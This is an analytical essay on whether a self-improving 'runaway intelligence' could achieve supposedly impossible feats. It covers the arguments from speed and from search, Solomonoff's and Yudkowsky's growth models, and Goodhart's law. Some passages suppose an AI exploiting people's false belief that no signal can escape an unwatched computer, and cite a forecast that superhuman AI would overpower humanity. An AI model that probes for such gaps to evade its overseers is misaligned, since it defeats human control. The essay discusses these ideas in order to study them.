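# Would a runaway intelligence do what people think impossible? The arguments from speed, from search and from physical limits

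## What the argument claims and where it came from

Some early writers on artificial intelligence held that a machine able to improve itself would soon do things that people had judged impossible. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made this claim at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that developments people had expected only in "a million years" (if ever) would likely happen in the next century, because technology would create minds greater than human. He called the creation of such minds the Singularity because he thought older models of the future would fail beyond it, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

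Vinge makes two claims in his sentence. The first is that developments that would have taken people a very long time will come soon. Fitting a million years of progress into a hundred would require research to run ten thousand times faster on average. The second claim, in the parenthesis, is that some things people thought would never happen will happen. A faster mind could make the first claim true even if the second is false.

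The figure of a million years in Vinge's essay comes from the habits of "hard" science-fiction writers, who had once set fantasies such as galactic empires millions of years ahead and now found that their extrapolations reached the unknowable much sooner. It isn't an estimate of difficulty, because nobody had worked out how much research such an empire would take.

### Good's argument

The mechanism behind the forecast is older than Vinge's essay. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces one version to 1951, when Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers. The statistician I. J. Good added the feedback loop in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur.

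Good developed the idea in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, then in a paper he drafted in April 1963 and amended in May 1964. These dates come from his footnote, which is reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. The paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), appeared in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this process an intelligence explosion; a system undergoing one is a runaway intelligence. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough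 to tell them how to keep it under control.

The philosopher David Chalmers later filled in the steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that if people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines. Chalmers added the condition that no "defeater" intervenes, by which he meant a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

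Calling each machine "more intelligent" than the last does not set a minimum size for the improvement. If the first machine scored 100 on some scale, and later designs added 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, each machine would beat its predecessor but none would ever reach 120. Each generation might also take longer than the last, because the definition does not include speed. The definition compares machines only with people, so a machine could outthink every human who ever lived and still be unable to send a signal faster than light. Good did consider speed elsewhere in the paper, where he gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and people the advantage in imagination. He declined to guess what principles the later machines would use.

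The words "any man" leave another gap, because people design computers in teams. A machine could outperform each engineer individually and still do worse than several thousand of them working together. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) closed this gap by defining an intelligence explosion as ending in systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". That definition leaves open how a machine gets from beating one person to beating all of them.

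### From Solomonoff to the 1998 debate

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, set out separate milestones in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) for a machine with roughly one person's problem-solving ability, for a capacity near that of the whole computer science community, and for a capacity many times larger. He allowed about ten years for building ten thousand copies of the human-level machine, which he took to match the community. He estimated that this capacity would grow by a factor of at least a hundred in about eleven more years. His equations gave an infinite capacity at that date, which he took as a sign that they were breaking down.

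Solomonoff illustrated the result by asking his readers to suppose that the inventions of the previous hundred years, including relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and digital computers, had all arrived in a single year. Human scientists produced all of these at the ordinary pace, so the example supports the claim that a runaway intelligence would work faster, but not that it would do what people think impossible.

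In his 1993 essay, Vinge borrowed Good's loop and added an analogy. People outpace natural selection because they can try things out in their heads, and machines would run such trials faster still. He also wrote that the forecast could fail if brains had far more computing power than most researchers believed, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds were sound. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because the design work could not be automated, leaving very powerful computers but no runaway.

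In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, used the loop to make a forecast on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Yudkowsky (1996) predicted that computing power would go to infinity four years after machine researchers reached human equivalence. The economist Robin Hanson had already objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Hanson (1996) replied to the new forecast in the same thread that "Computer power does not equal smartness." Yudkowsky's early posts are good evidence of how the argument ran in the 1990s but not of what he believes now, since he calls everything he dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete" on his website.

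The fullest early exchange came in 1998, when Hanson, Yudkowsky, the philosophers Max More and Nick Bostrom, the physicist Michael Nielsen and the transhumanist writer Anders Sandberg responded to Vinge's essay. More and Hanson disputed the pace; Nielsen asked what known physics would still forbid. In a two-week list discussion that September among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge reduced his point to two statements: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues, and that the progress it brings would be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. In neither did he mention a million years or anything impossible. Hanson gave up ("Uncle"), complaining that Vinge held dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the change would come but would not elaborate on them or defend them. The complaint has some force, since anyone assessing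 the stronger claim has to assemble the case for it from other people's arguments.

### Three senses of "impossible"

Clark (1996), a contributor to the Extropians list, addressed the stronger claim directly in *The Singularity and the Impossible*, written in what he called a silly and irresponsible mood. He set aside immortality, nanotechnology, superhuman intelligence and uploading (the transfer of a mind to a computer) because he considered them already known to be possible. He wanted to discuss things "thought to be impossible, or at least not proven to be possible". He was certain that the first seven items on his list were impossible, but he still gave odds, based on gut feeling, that he was wrong. His phrase groups together cases that need separate treatment.

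Something is *practically impossible* when nobody can do it with present tools, knowledge or money. In 1985, for example, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain would cost ten million dollars, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion. He expected falling computer prices alone to reduce that total to 100 million within forty years. Human engineers remove obstacles of this kind all the time. The claim that a runaway intelligence would remove more of them adds very little, because it follows almost directly from calling the machine a better engineer.

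A *presumed impossibility* is something that experts think nobody can do, though no established law forbids it. Chalmers cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that no computational machine could ever emulate human thought. Chalmers rejects their arguments and adds that an intelligent machine need not be a computer in the classical sense anyway. The claim about runaway intelligence is contested for this category because experts have misjudged some of the things in it, while others really are impossible for reasons nobody has yet worked out. More intelligence would help with the first kind, but could at most prove that the second kind is impossible. The claim therefore depends on how many presumed impossibilities are of each kind, which is hard to know in advance. It also requires experts to have been wrong at least once, since an intelligence explosion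 needs a thinking machine of some kind.

Something is *physically impossible* when well-tested physical law or a mathematical proof rules it out. For example, a machine could send a signal faster than light only if relativity were wrong in a way that no test has revealed. Good's argument gives no reason to expect that, because it concerns how well machines think, and the evidence for relativity does not depend on who is thinking. A claim that a runaway intelligence would do physically impossible things is therefore extraordinary and needs evidence against the law in question. Chalmers, who takes the intelligence explosion seriously, accepts that physical law would cap both intelligence and speed, but thinks human brains are probably far below the cap.

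The border between these categories was already in dispute in 1997. In *Re: Constraints on the "singularity"*, Yudkowsky (1997) declared that anyone who wanted to place a physical constraint on "the Powers", meaning superintelligences, must first place it on him, and he promised to rebut each one. Sandberg replied that Yudkowsky would have to use known physics, or extrapolations marked as such, since otherwise he could always win by invoking "unobtainium". In a passage that Naam (1997) quoted in the same thread, Yudkowsky seems to accept those terms. He wrote that he was not claiming that any given technology was feasible, only that under the known laws the limit was practical, not theoretical.

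Sandberg's condition is the right one, because an argument that may rely on undiscovered physics can be used to prove anything. Yudkowsky's move is legitimate under that condition. If a supposed law of nature turns out on inspection to be an engineering problem, the feat belongs with the practical impossibilities, for which the claim is easy to believe. But each feat needs its own inspection, because showing that one supposed limit is an engineering problem is no evidence that the speed of light is one too.

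### Speed, quality and takeoff

Hanson's remark that computer power is not smartness points to a distinction Vinge had drawn three years earlier. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than he does. He called this prisoner's advantage, an ordinary human mind with a great deal of time, "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight if a dog's mind were run at very high speed. The later names are *speed superintelligence*, for a mind that does what a human mind does but much faster, and *quality superintelligence*, for a mind that thinks better than any human. Chalmers points out that growth in speed and growth in intelligence are logically independent, so either could run away without the other, although together they would reinforce each other.

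A speed superintelligence could reach whatever people would have reached with enough time, which covers the "million years" half of Vinge's sentence. Speed doesn't help with the other half, the things people would never have found however long they worked. Those would take a better kind of thinking, or a search through options that people would not have considered.

It is much harder to say what better thinking would consist of. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it can comprehend and what it can invent. He then imagined a mind to which everything people can invent with effort is obvious. He left open whether such a mind would also have new kinds of thought, and admitted that the whole idea had taken him perhaps thirty seconds. His definition offers a way to recognize a quality superintelligence, but no reason to think one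 can exist.

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes days to months, and a slow one takes years to decades. In 1993 Vinge wrote of the world changing within a month or two, or even a day or two. In 1998 he spoke of "hard" and "soft" takeoffs and ranked the scenarios by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He ranked a very hard takeoff, arising from finely distributed computer networks, as most likely. Second was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software. Chalmers gave "within decades" as the timescale for each step beyond human level, which he considered conservative.

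The speed of takeoff matters less to the question of impossibility than the drama of the fast version suggests. A slow takeoff that reached the same level of intelligence would make the same feats possible, only later, and Vinge's century leaves room for several decades of delay. But a fast takeoff requires building, testing and getting permission to keep pace with the machine's thinking, unless the machine can do without them.

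There are four positions in this debate. The argument from speed is that a faster mind would compress centuries of research into a short time. The argument from search is that a powerful optimiser would find what people had overlooked. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and not I. J. Good, applies to the argument from search but not to the argument from speed. It holds that a measure standing in for a goal stops tracking that goal under strong optimisation. One reply to the two arguments is that physics and mathematics set limits we already know. The other is that experiments, factories and institutions would slow progress. The people who hold these positions disagree about how far to trust human judgements that something is impossible, whether research by machines would keep accelerating, and how much experimental work can be replaced by thinking.

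## The argument from speed

The argument from speed begins with Vinge's comparison between natural selection and thought. Vinge wrote that in natural selection "the world acts as its own simulator". An animal with a new trait lives or dies, and the result takes a generation. An engineer can imagine a bridge failing in several ways in one afternoon, without endangering anyone. Vinge thought this ability let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He expected machines to open a period as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

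In the 1998 debate, Hal Finney added that the machines' simulations could also be larger and more detailed than anything a person can hold in mind. His example was the chess computer Deep Blue, which could look through billions of positions (Finney and colleagues). But chess is a favorable example, because programmers know its rules completely and can simulate a game exactly. The accuracy of a simulated bridge depends on how well the engineer understands steel and wind, and running the simulation a million times faster doesn't correct errors in the model.

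Hanson objected in the same discussion that history shows no such link between speed and progress. Progress quickened enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, while brains ran at the same speed. Computers then became vastly faster during the twentieth century, but the rate of progress hardly changed. Finney replied that many things affect progress and that the world might still have too little computing power to matter. Hanson's first fact shows that progress can speed up for other reasons, which Vinge could accept. His second fact is weaker evidence than it seems, because the argument concerns machines that do all of a researcher's thinking, while twentieth-century computers did engineers' calculations without making the engineers think faster.

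### Researchers who speed up research

Eight years before Vinge's essay, Solomonoff had written equations for what happens when such machines work on computers. He let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, counting machines alongside people, and *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. He then made two assumptions:

- The community grows at the rate *R* times *x*, where *R* is the yearly spending on machine researchers. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. If *R* is 0.1, it buys a tenth of that.
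- The price of computing falls faster when more researchers work on it. A community of the original size halves the price every four years, and a community twice as large halves it every two.

Together these give d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2, where *A* is about 0.173. The squared term produces the runaway. Once *c* is large, a community that doubles in size grows four times as fast, because it has twice as many members and each doubling takes half as long. For any positive budget, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time, which Solomonoff calculated as 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. (Solving his equation again gives about a tenth of a year less in each case, which doesn't affect the argument.) Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

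Nearly all of the growth comes at the end. With *R* at 0.1, the community takes almost ten years to reach ten times its original size and about one more year to reach a hundred times. Its calculated size becomes infinite six weeks later, but Solomonoff did not believe that final step and claimed only the hundredfold growth. He also saw that his second assumption depended on future discoveries. Computing had kept getting cheaper because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would follow.

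Solomonoff's *c* counts researchers and does not measure how fast each one thinks. Speed matters because some work has to happen in order. Ten thousand mathematicians cannot take the second step of a proof until one of them has taken the first, while a single mathematician who thinks ten thousand times faster can take both almost at once. Solomonoff expected large machines to avoid some of this delay because their parts could share everything they held in full detail, whereas human scientists pool their ideas mainly by talking, which is slow. He concluded that *n* times the capacity would yield much more than *n* times the science. He had no measurements to support this, and a critic could as easily guess that it would yield less than *n* times as much.

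### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky's version of the loop leaves out the budget and relies only on speed. He sketched it in his mailing-list post of 16 November 1996 and explained it more fully in an essay, *Staring Into The Singularity*, which he announced two days later in a post headed *Sites*. He started from Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, which he assumed takes two years when human researchers do the work.

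Suppose that computers become as capable as those researchers and take over the work. They need two years for the next doubling, as people would have. They now think twice as fast, so the two years of thinking that go into the following doubling take them only one calendar year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. After ten doublings the machines run about a thousand times faster than at the start, and the next doubling is 17 hours away. The waits add up to

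2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Each wait takes half of the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. No physical computer could complete the series, but even a small part of it would be alarming.

Yudkowsky's series depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same two years of thinking, however many have gone before. Hanson had already told him that the outcome depends on how the difficulty of the task grows. To make this exact, suppose each doubling needs *k* times as much research as the last. The machines have become twice as fast in the meantime, so each wait is *k*/2 times as long as the one before. Counting from *n* = 0, the *n*th wait is 2(*k*/2)ⁿ years. If *k* is less than 2, the waits shrink and add up to 4/(2 − *k*) years; otherwise, their total is infinite.

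A millionfold speed-up takes twenty doublings, and the formula gives the time needed for those as well:

| *k* | First four waits (years) | Time to infinite speed | Time to a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | 40 years | 26 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | never | 40 years |
| 2.1 | 2, 2.1, 2.21, 2.32 | never | 66 years |
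| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 | never | 686 years |
| 4 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | never | 2.1 million years |

At *k* = 2, the machines get faster at the same rate as the work gets harder, so growth is ordinary exponential growth. Above 2, each doubling of speed takes longer than the last. At *k* = 4, growth is only linear, and the machines gain the same amount of speed every year.

Economists call a value like *k* = 2 a "knife-edge". The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), explained in *The singularity and the knife-edge* that the term describes a case where only one value of a key parameter is consistent with stable growth. His parameter was the demand for computation, but the description fits here too. He also warned that such reasoning is tricky, since there may be good reasons for the parameter to be close to the edge.

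The table shows a sharp threshold only for reaching infinite speed. Raising *k* from 1.9 to 2.1 changes the time to infinite speed from 40 years to never, but the time to a millionfold speed-up only from 26 years to 66. Vinge's claim about a million years of progress in one century is finite, so the second comparison is the relevant one. If *k* is 2, the machines will have done a million years of thinking after about 38 calendar years. Even at *k* = 2.25, where there is no runaway, they will have done so after about 94. In 1998 Hanson allowed that growth might come to double every two years, but was not sure that this would be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. It would be far too slow for a world that changes in a month or two, but fast enough for the million years, provided that the rest of research kept up with the thinking.

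*SingularityisNear Appendix*, the mathematical appendix to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, contains the same threshold in continuous form. A quantity that grows at a rate equal to itself raised to the power *a* reaches infinity in finite time if *a* is greater than 1. For Yudkowsky's series, *a* is 2 minus the base-2 logarithm of *k*, so *k* = 1 gives a power of 2, as in Solomonoff's squared term, and *k* = 2 gives a power of exactly 1. But Kurzweil found infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite. He thought past trends fitted a double exponential, which rises faster than an ordinary exponential but is finite at any given time.

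### What the past doublings cost

Computer speeds had doubled at a steady rate for decades, but the research going into each doubling had been rising all along, so *k* can't be inferred from the steady rate alone. William Kitchen, another subscriber to the Extropians list, explained this the day after Yudkowsky's post. Engineers already used computers to design computers, with simulators, layout programs and compilers that improved with every generation of machine, and the number of designers had also grown considerably. Kitchen expected machine researchers to bring "a shorter, but still constant" doubling time, which is what happens when *k* is 2.

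By his argument, if the doubling time holds steady, *k* equals the factor by which research effort grows from one doubling to the next. If effort had grown by 10 per cent a year during two-year doublings, *k* would be 1.21, and machine researchers would produce a runaway in about five years. If effort had instead doubled every two years, *k* would be 2 and there would be no runaway. The chart of computer speeds would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a measurement of research effort. Economists usually report this as *r*, the returns to research. Over a long run of doublings, *k* below 2 corresponds to *r* above 1.

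Hanson made a similar complaint in 1998, although he called Yudkowsky's series the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. He couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky meant that progress depends on all the thinking in the world or only on thinking about computer hardware. He objected to the first reading because the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in doubling times, and to the second because he did not expect that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve the doubling time. Damien Sullivan, who had also noticed that each chip helps engineers to design the next one, asked in the same exchange whether the loop would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential" and answered, "I don't see why."

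These objections show that Yudkowsky's *k* = 1 is a guess rather than a finding, but they don't show that *k* is above 2. Hanson's test is also somewhat unfair to the argument from speed. Doubling the number of engineers less than doubles progress, because they get in each other's way and wait for each other's results. An engineering team that thinks twice as fast has the same meetings in half the time. Evidence from headcounts therefore probably understates how strong the loop would be for faster minds, though nobody in the exchange tried to estimate by how much.

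Yudkowsky returned to the question years later in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), where he imagined giving Intel's engineers much slower or much faster computers. He guessed that the doubling time would barely change, perhaps from eighteen months to seventeen or nineteen, because as far as he knew the speed and price of computing were not what limited those engineers. If he was right, Kitchen had overrated how much computers helped. But his guess leaves open what did limit the engineers. Machines that think faster would remove the limit if it was the engineers' own thinking, but not if it was the time needed to build a factory or test a batch of chips.

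Eugene Leitl also disputed whether the doublings would continue at all. He replied in 1996 that computing was already in its "saturation zone", since memory bandwidth was hardly rising, and he expected jumps separated by long waits for new technology. This pattern would not break the loop, because a faster researcher also shortens the wait for an invention, but it does make a single constant *k* look artificial. A real series might have a *k* of 1.2 for fifteen doublings and then reach a problem that takes a thousand times as much work as the one before it.

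### An illustration and a least case

Yudkowsky did not defend the series as a forecast for long. Replying to Hanson on 18 September 1998, he wrote that he had meant it as an illustration of explosive growth and positive feedback, and that it was "not a technical argument in favor of it". He said it was not plausible as an actual scenario, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly the abilities and doubling time of human researchers. In 1996, by contrast, he had boasted that "recursive Moore's Law" could outrun any task, however steeply its difficulty rose. That was half right. If computing speed did go to infinity, every other finite task could be completed, but speed can only go to infinity if the task of doubling it is easy enough.

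He still thought the series was useful as what he called a least-case argument. He asked whether his critics would accept that the world in a million or a billion years would look to us as if it had gone through a Singularity. Anyone who says yes, he argued, already believes the transformation is possible and only insists that it happen at a comfortable pace. But that pace is the pace of human researchers, and there is no reason for progress to keep to it once technology can speed them up.

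This is the best form of the argument from speed. It requires only a large speed-up and the admission that people would get there eventually, not infinity or even a value for *k*. Its weak point is the name "least case". The series does leave out better thinking and new kinds of hardware, such as quantum computers, but it also makes the generous assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. A true least case would have to be pessimistic about that work too, and with *k* at 2.5 the millionfold speed-up takes nearly seven centuries.

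By then Yudkowsky was putting more weight on software than on hardware. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he treated a machine's computing power as roughly fixed in the short run and asked what happens when it rewrites its own code. A gain in intelligence lets the machine make its code more efficient, and the more efficient code makes it more intelligent. The process sustains itself if each gain produces another at least as large, and stalls if the gains shrink too quickly. This is the same condition that *k* expresses for hardware, and he had no measurements for the software version either. He listed the possible outcomes as growth that continues forever, growth that reaches infinity in finite time, and growth that dies out far above the human level. In a later defence of the argument, Muehlhauser and Salamon gave up more of the original premises, assuming neither that Moore's law would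 continue nor that faster computers would mean faster thought.

### A year in half a minute

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through a subjective year in roughly 30 seconds, a century in 53 minutes, and the time since Newton published his *Principia* in about three hours. A much smaller speed-up is enough to upset a forecast. At a hundred times human speed, a century of thinking fits into a year, which is the rate of invention Solomonoff asked his readers to picture.

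When someone says "not for three hundred years", they are usually expressing an estimate of work as a date. They estimate how much remains to be discovered and divide it by the pace of discovery, which has always been the pace of human researchers. If the researchers think a thousand times faster and the work consists entirely of thinking, three hundred years becomes less than four months. The forecaster may judge the difficulty perfectly and still overestimate the time a thousandfold. A long human timescale is therefore poor evidence that something will stay out of reach of a runaway intelligence. It is better evidence when much of that time would be spent waiting for experiments or construction, which need not speed up with the thinking.

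The argument from speed does not apply when people mean "never" literally. Someone who says that no signal will ever travel faster than light is not estimating how much work it would take, and an endless wait divided by a million is still endless. But people also say "never" when they mean that something would take longer than they can imagine. The argument covers those cases, because they are long estimates. It offers no way to recognise them, however, so it cannot show that a particular feat thought physically impossible is only practically impossible. The least-case argument has the same difficulty, because a critic who believes that people would fail even in a billion years does not accept its starting point.

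Vinge suggested a further limit that his readers tend to overlook. He wrote that a mind whose capacity never grows cannot go on forever, because within a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. At a millionfold speed-up, three thousand years pass in a little over a day. He guessed that a merely fast mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. This matters to the claim about compressed centuries because the research of past centuries was the work of successive generations, and the newcomers often had no attachment to what their teachers believed. To compress history, the machines would have to speed up a whole community of researchers, including the training of new ones. Solomonoff's machines have an advantage here, since he expected the first one to be expensive to train and the copies to be cheap, but exact copies of an old researcher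 would share its attachment to what it already believed.

### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge thought speed was the less important part of superhuman intelligence, as his example of the fast-thinking dog was meant to show. In the 1998 discussion, he applied the same point to Bostrom's scenario of uploaded human minds. He wrote that uploading avoids most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible, since it copies a mind that already works. In its most conservative form, however, it gives only weak superhumanity. The uploads would run faster but "would not become much greater within themselves", and even if they were immortal, they would stay within the limits of the original blueprint. To the outside world, they would still be superhumans of a kind.

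The importance of this concession depends on whether people are like the dog. A dog could never learn calculus, however long it had, but people have language and writing, so they can store a half-finished argument, come back to it, and hand it to someone else. Sullivan observed that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, yet companies build them. A fast community of human-level minds might therefore reach many results that no individual could hold in mind at once. We don't know whether it would reach everything a better mind could, and the comparison with a dog can't settle the question, because dogs lack the language and writing that let human thought accumulate.

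The AI researcher Marcus Hutter examined the difference between speed and intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers. He imagined a society of machine minds living in a virtual world on ever faster hardware. If the virtual world speeds up together with its inhabitants, they notice no change unless they look at a clock outside. People outside see activity that becomes too fast to follow and, in the extreme case, looks like noise. Neither group would perceive an intelligence explosion, and Hutter concluded that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion.

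A mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not can deliberate for longer between one event and the next, so it may make better decisions. Vinge's prisoner, for example, has a million times more thinking time than his captors. A chess player who had a year to think about each reply would look like a genius to an opponent who moves every thirty seconds, although the player would only feel well prepared. People outside could therefore perceive an intelligence explosion while the fast mind perceives a slow world. Hutter also considered the reverse case, in which only the surroundings speed up and the mind receives more information for each decision. A mind running a million times faster than its surroundings receives less information for each decision, and would wait about 2,700 subjective years for the result of a one-day experiment.

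## The argument from search

The argument from search concerns discoveries that speed alone would not bring. People assume certain things are impossible, so engineers don't design for them, investors don't fund them, and guards don't watch for them. Nobody can directly check what is really impossible, and some of these assumptions are probably wrong. A system that searches hard for ways to reach a goal need not be limited by them. If something wrongly assumed impossible would help reach the goal, a strong enough search is likely to find it.

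A burglar does the same thing on a small scale. A shopkeeper may believe that nobody can get in at night without a key, because in twenty years nobody has. But few people who passed the shop in that time were looking for a way in. A burglar will examine the windows, the roof and the wall shared with the empty flat next door, and needs only one of them to be weaker than the shopkeeper thinks.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) contrasted such an agent with the uranium in a nuclear reactor. If an operator pushes a control rod into the pile, the bricks won't push it back out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons. Economists, however, routinely expect a rational agent to go around obstacles.

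He also distinguished two sources of a search's strength, the number of possibilities it examines and how intelligently it picks them. Natural selection may have gone through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms, without foresight, before it produced humans. Engineers have examined far fewer designs but chosen them much better, and their Saturn V rocket flies higher and faster than any falcon. A machine less clever than an engineer might still examine more designs than engineers can and choose them better than natural selection does.

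### Goodhart's law

Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The article *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of a rule that banks must hold capital reserves of 3 per cent. Accountants adjust the balance sheets to show the required figure, which then becomes a poorer guide to whether a bank is stable.

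A measure can also fail in this way when nobody is manipulating it. Suppose someone has to choose among ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, with estimates typically off by 2. The other five are worth minus 20 each, with estimates typically off by 100. Every estimate is right on average, but the action with the highest estimate will be one of the bad five about nine times in ten, because at least one of their five estimates will probably be far too high. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It generally gets worse as the search covers more options.

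Yudkowsky named the combination of the two effects "Goodhart's curse". He was concerned about an AI that strongly optimises some measure of what people want. Even without malice, it would tend to find the cases where the measure differs from what people want, because the measure is often highest in those cases.

Judgements of impossibility can fail in much the same way. The regularity here is that things people consider impossible don't happen. It has held up well against human engineers, who mostly learn from the same textbooks and rarely spend years on a project they believe to be hopeless. A much stronger search would test it far more severely. This application of Goodhart's law is a reconstruction. Yudkowsky developed Goodhart's curse for the problem of giving an AI the right values. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) discusses economic regulation,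 public policy, machine learning and AI alignment, but not the limits of technology. The law's record in banking is therefore no direct evidence about impossibility.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law. In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes a measure into a range where nobody has checked it, as when the wind is stronger than an instrument was built to record. This variant is the closest match here, because judgements of impossibility have also been tested only within a certain range. "Nobody can do this" often means that several good teams tried and failed for ten years with the equipment of their day.

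The *adversarial* variant involves an agent with goals of its own. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. An agent can exploit the list of impossibilities in a similar way when people rely on it for protection. If they leave a computer unwatched because they believe no signal can get out of it, a machine whose goals require sending one benefits from their error. In the *causal* variant, acting on a measure breaks its connection with the goal. For example, building many windmills can slow the wind that the planners measured. This variant matters less here because attempting a feat does not usually change whether it is possible.

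The *regressional* variant is a problem for the machine. If a measured value is the true value plus a random error, selecting the highest measurement also selects for error. When the true values and the errors vary equally, error makes up, on average, half of the amount by which an outstanding score exceeds the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. A machine has to judge most plans by its own model of the world before it tries them, and the plans that look best will often be those the model gets wrong. Its search might find one feat that people wrongly thought impossible, along with a hundred others that seem possible only because of errors in its model. The machine would need a better model or a real trial to tell them apart.

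*Goodhart's Curse* concedes that nobody has convincingly specified when the curse applies. If a measure and a goal are correlated along ordinary bell curves, choosing the option with the highest score is still the best way to do well on the goal. Similarly, a stronger search could leave most of the list of things people think impossible unchanged, either because the list is nearly right or because its mistakes are of no use to anyone.

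### Returns on unknown unknowns

Yudkowsky applied the idea of search to technology in the same 2013 paper, without mentioning Goodhart. He pointed out that people in the twenty-first century can do things that would have looked like magic in the eleventh, although a thousand years isn't long, and that humans are incomprehensible to chimpanzees, although their brains are similar in structure. He concluded that more speed or better brain algorithms had a significant chance of delivering almost any capability. He called the analogy important "albeit dangerous". It is dangerous because it includes only feats that turned out to be possible and leaves out those like perpetual motion, which people in the eleventh century also wanted and we still don't have.

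His main argument is about selection. Things we don't know about could be good or bad for an agent. There might be a contract that costs a penny and could lose the signer a quadrillion dollars, but a superintelligence wouldn't sign it. Since it can use the good surprises and avoid the bad ones, our ignorance of what options exist should raise our estimate of what it can achieve.

Suppose the value of each undiscovered possibility comes from a bell curve centred on zero. An agent that picks one at random gains nothing on average, but the best of ten is worth about 1.5 standard deviations, the best of a thousand about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Searching therefore helps even when the average possibility is worthless, but searching a million options instead of a thousand improves the result by only about half. If a few possibilities were enormously more valuable than the rest,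 the value of the best find could instead grow in proportion to the size of the search. Nobody knows which pattern undiscovered technology follows, and the strength of the argument depends heavily on the answer. Yudkowsky also described the pessimistic case, in which search spaces are so vast that each further step in performance requires multiplying the computing power.

He did not assume that discoveries would always remove limits. Modern physics includes limits that were unknown in the nineteenth century, such as the speed of light. He also allowed that a superintelligence might exceed what present physics permits, which is a much stronger claim than the argument from search requires.

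Two years later, in Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) called the ability to find such solutions *strong cognitive uncontainability*. An agent has it when it knows facts that we don't and can use them in strategies that we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but not a complete drawing of an air conditioner, because understanding why it works requires facts that nobody had yet discovered.

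Surprising strategies don't always require superior intelligence, however. The same article points out that a program could search a region that people handle badly and still be less competent than they are overall. The argument from search can therefore apply to a machine that is neither a speed superintelligence nor a quality superintelligence, provided that it searches where people don't.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book predicts that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that they compare fighting such a machine to an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army. An officer of 1825 could have prepared for better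 muskets but not for radar, because nobody had discovered radio waves.

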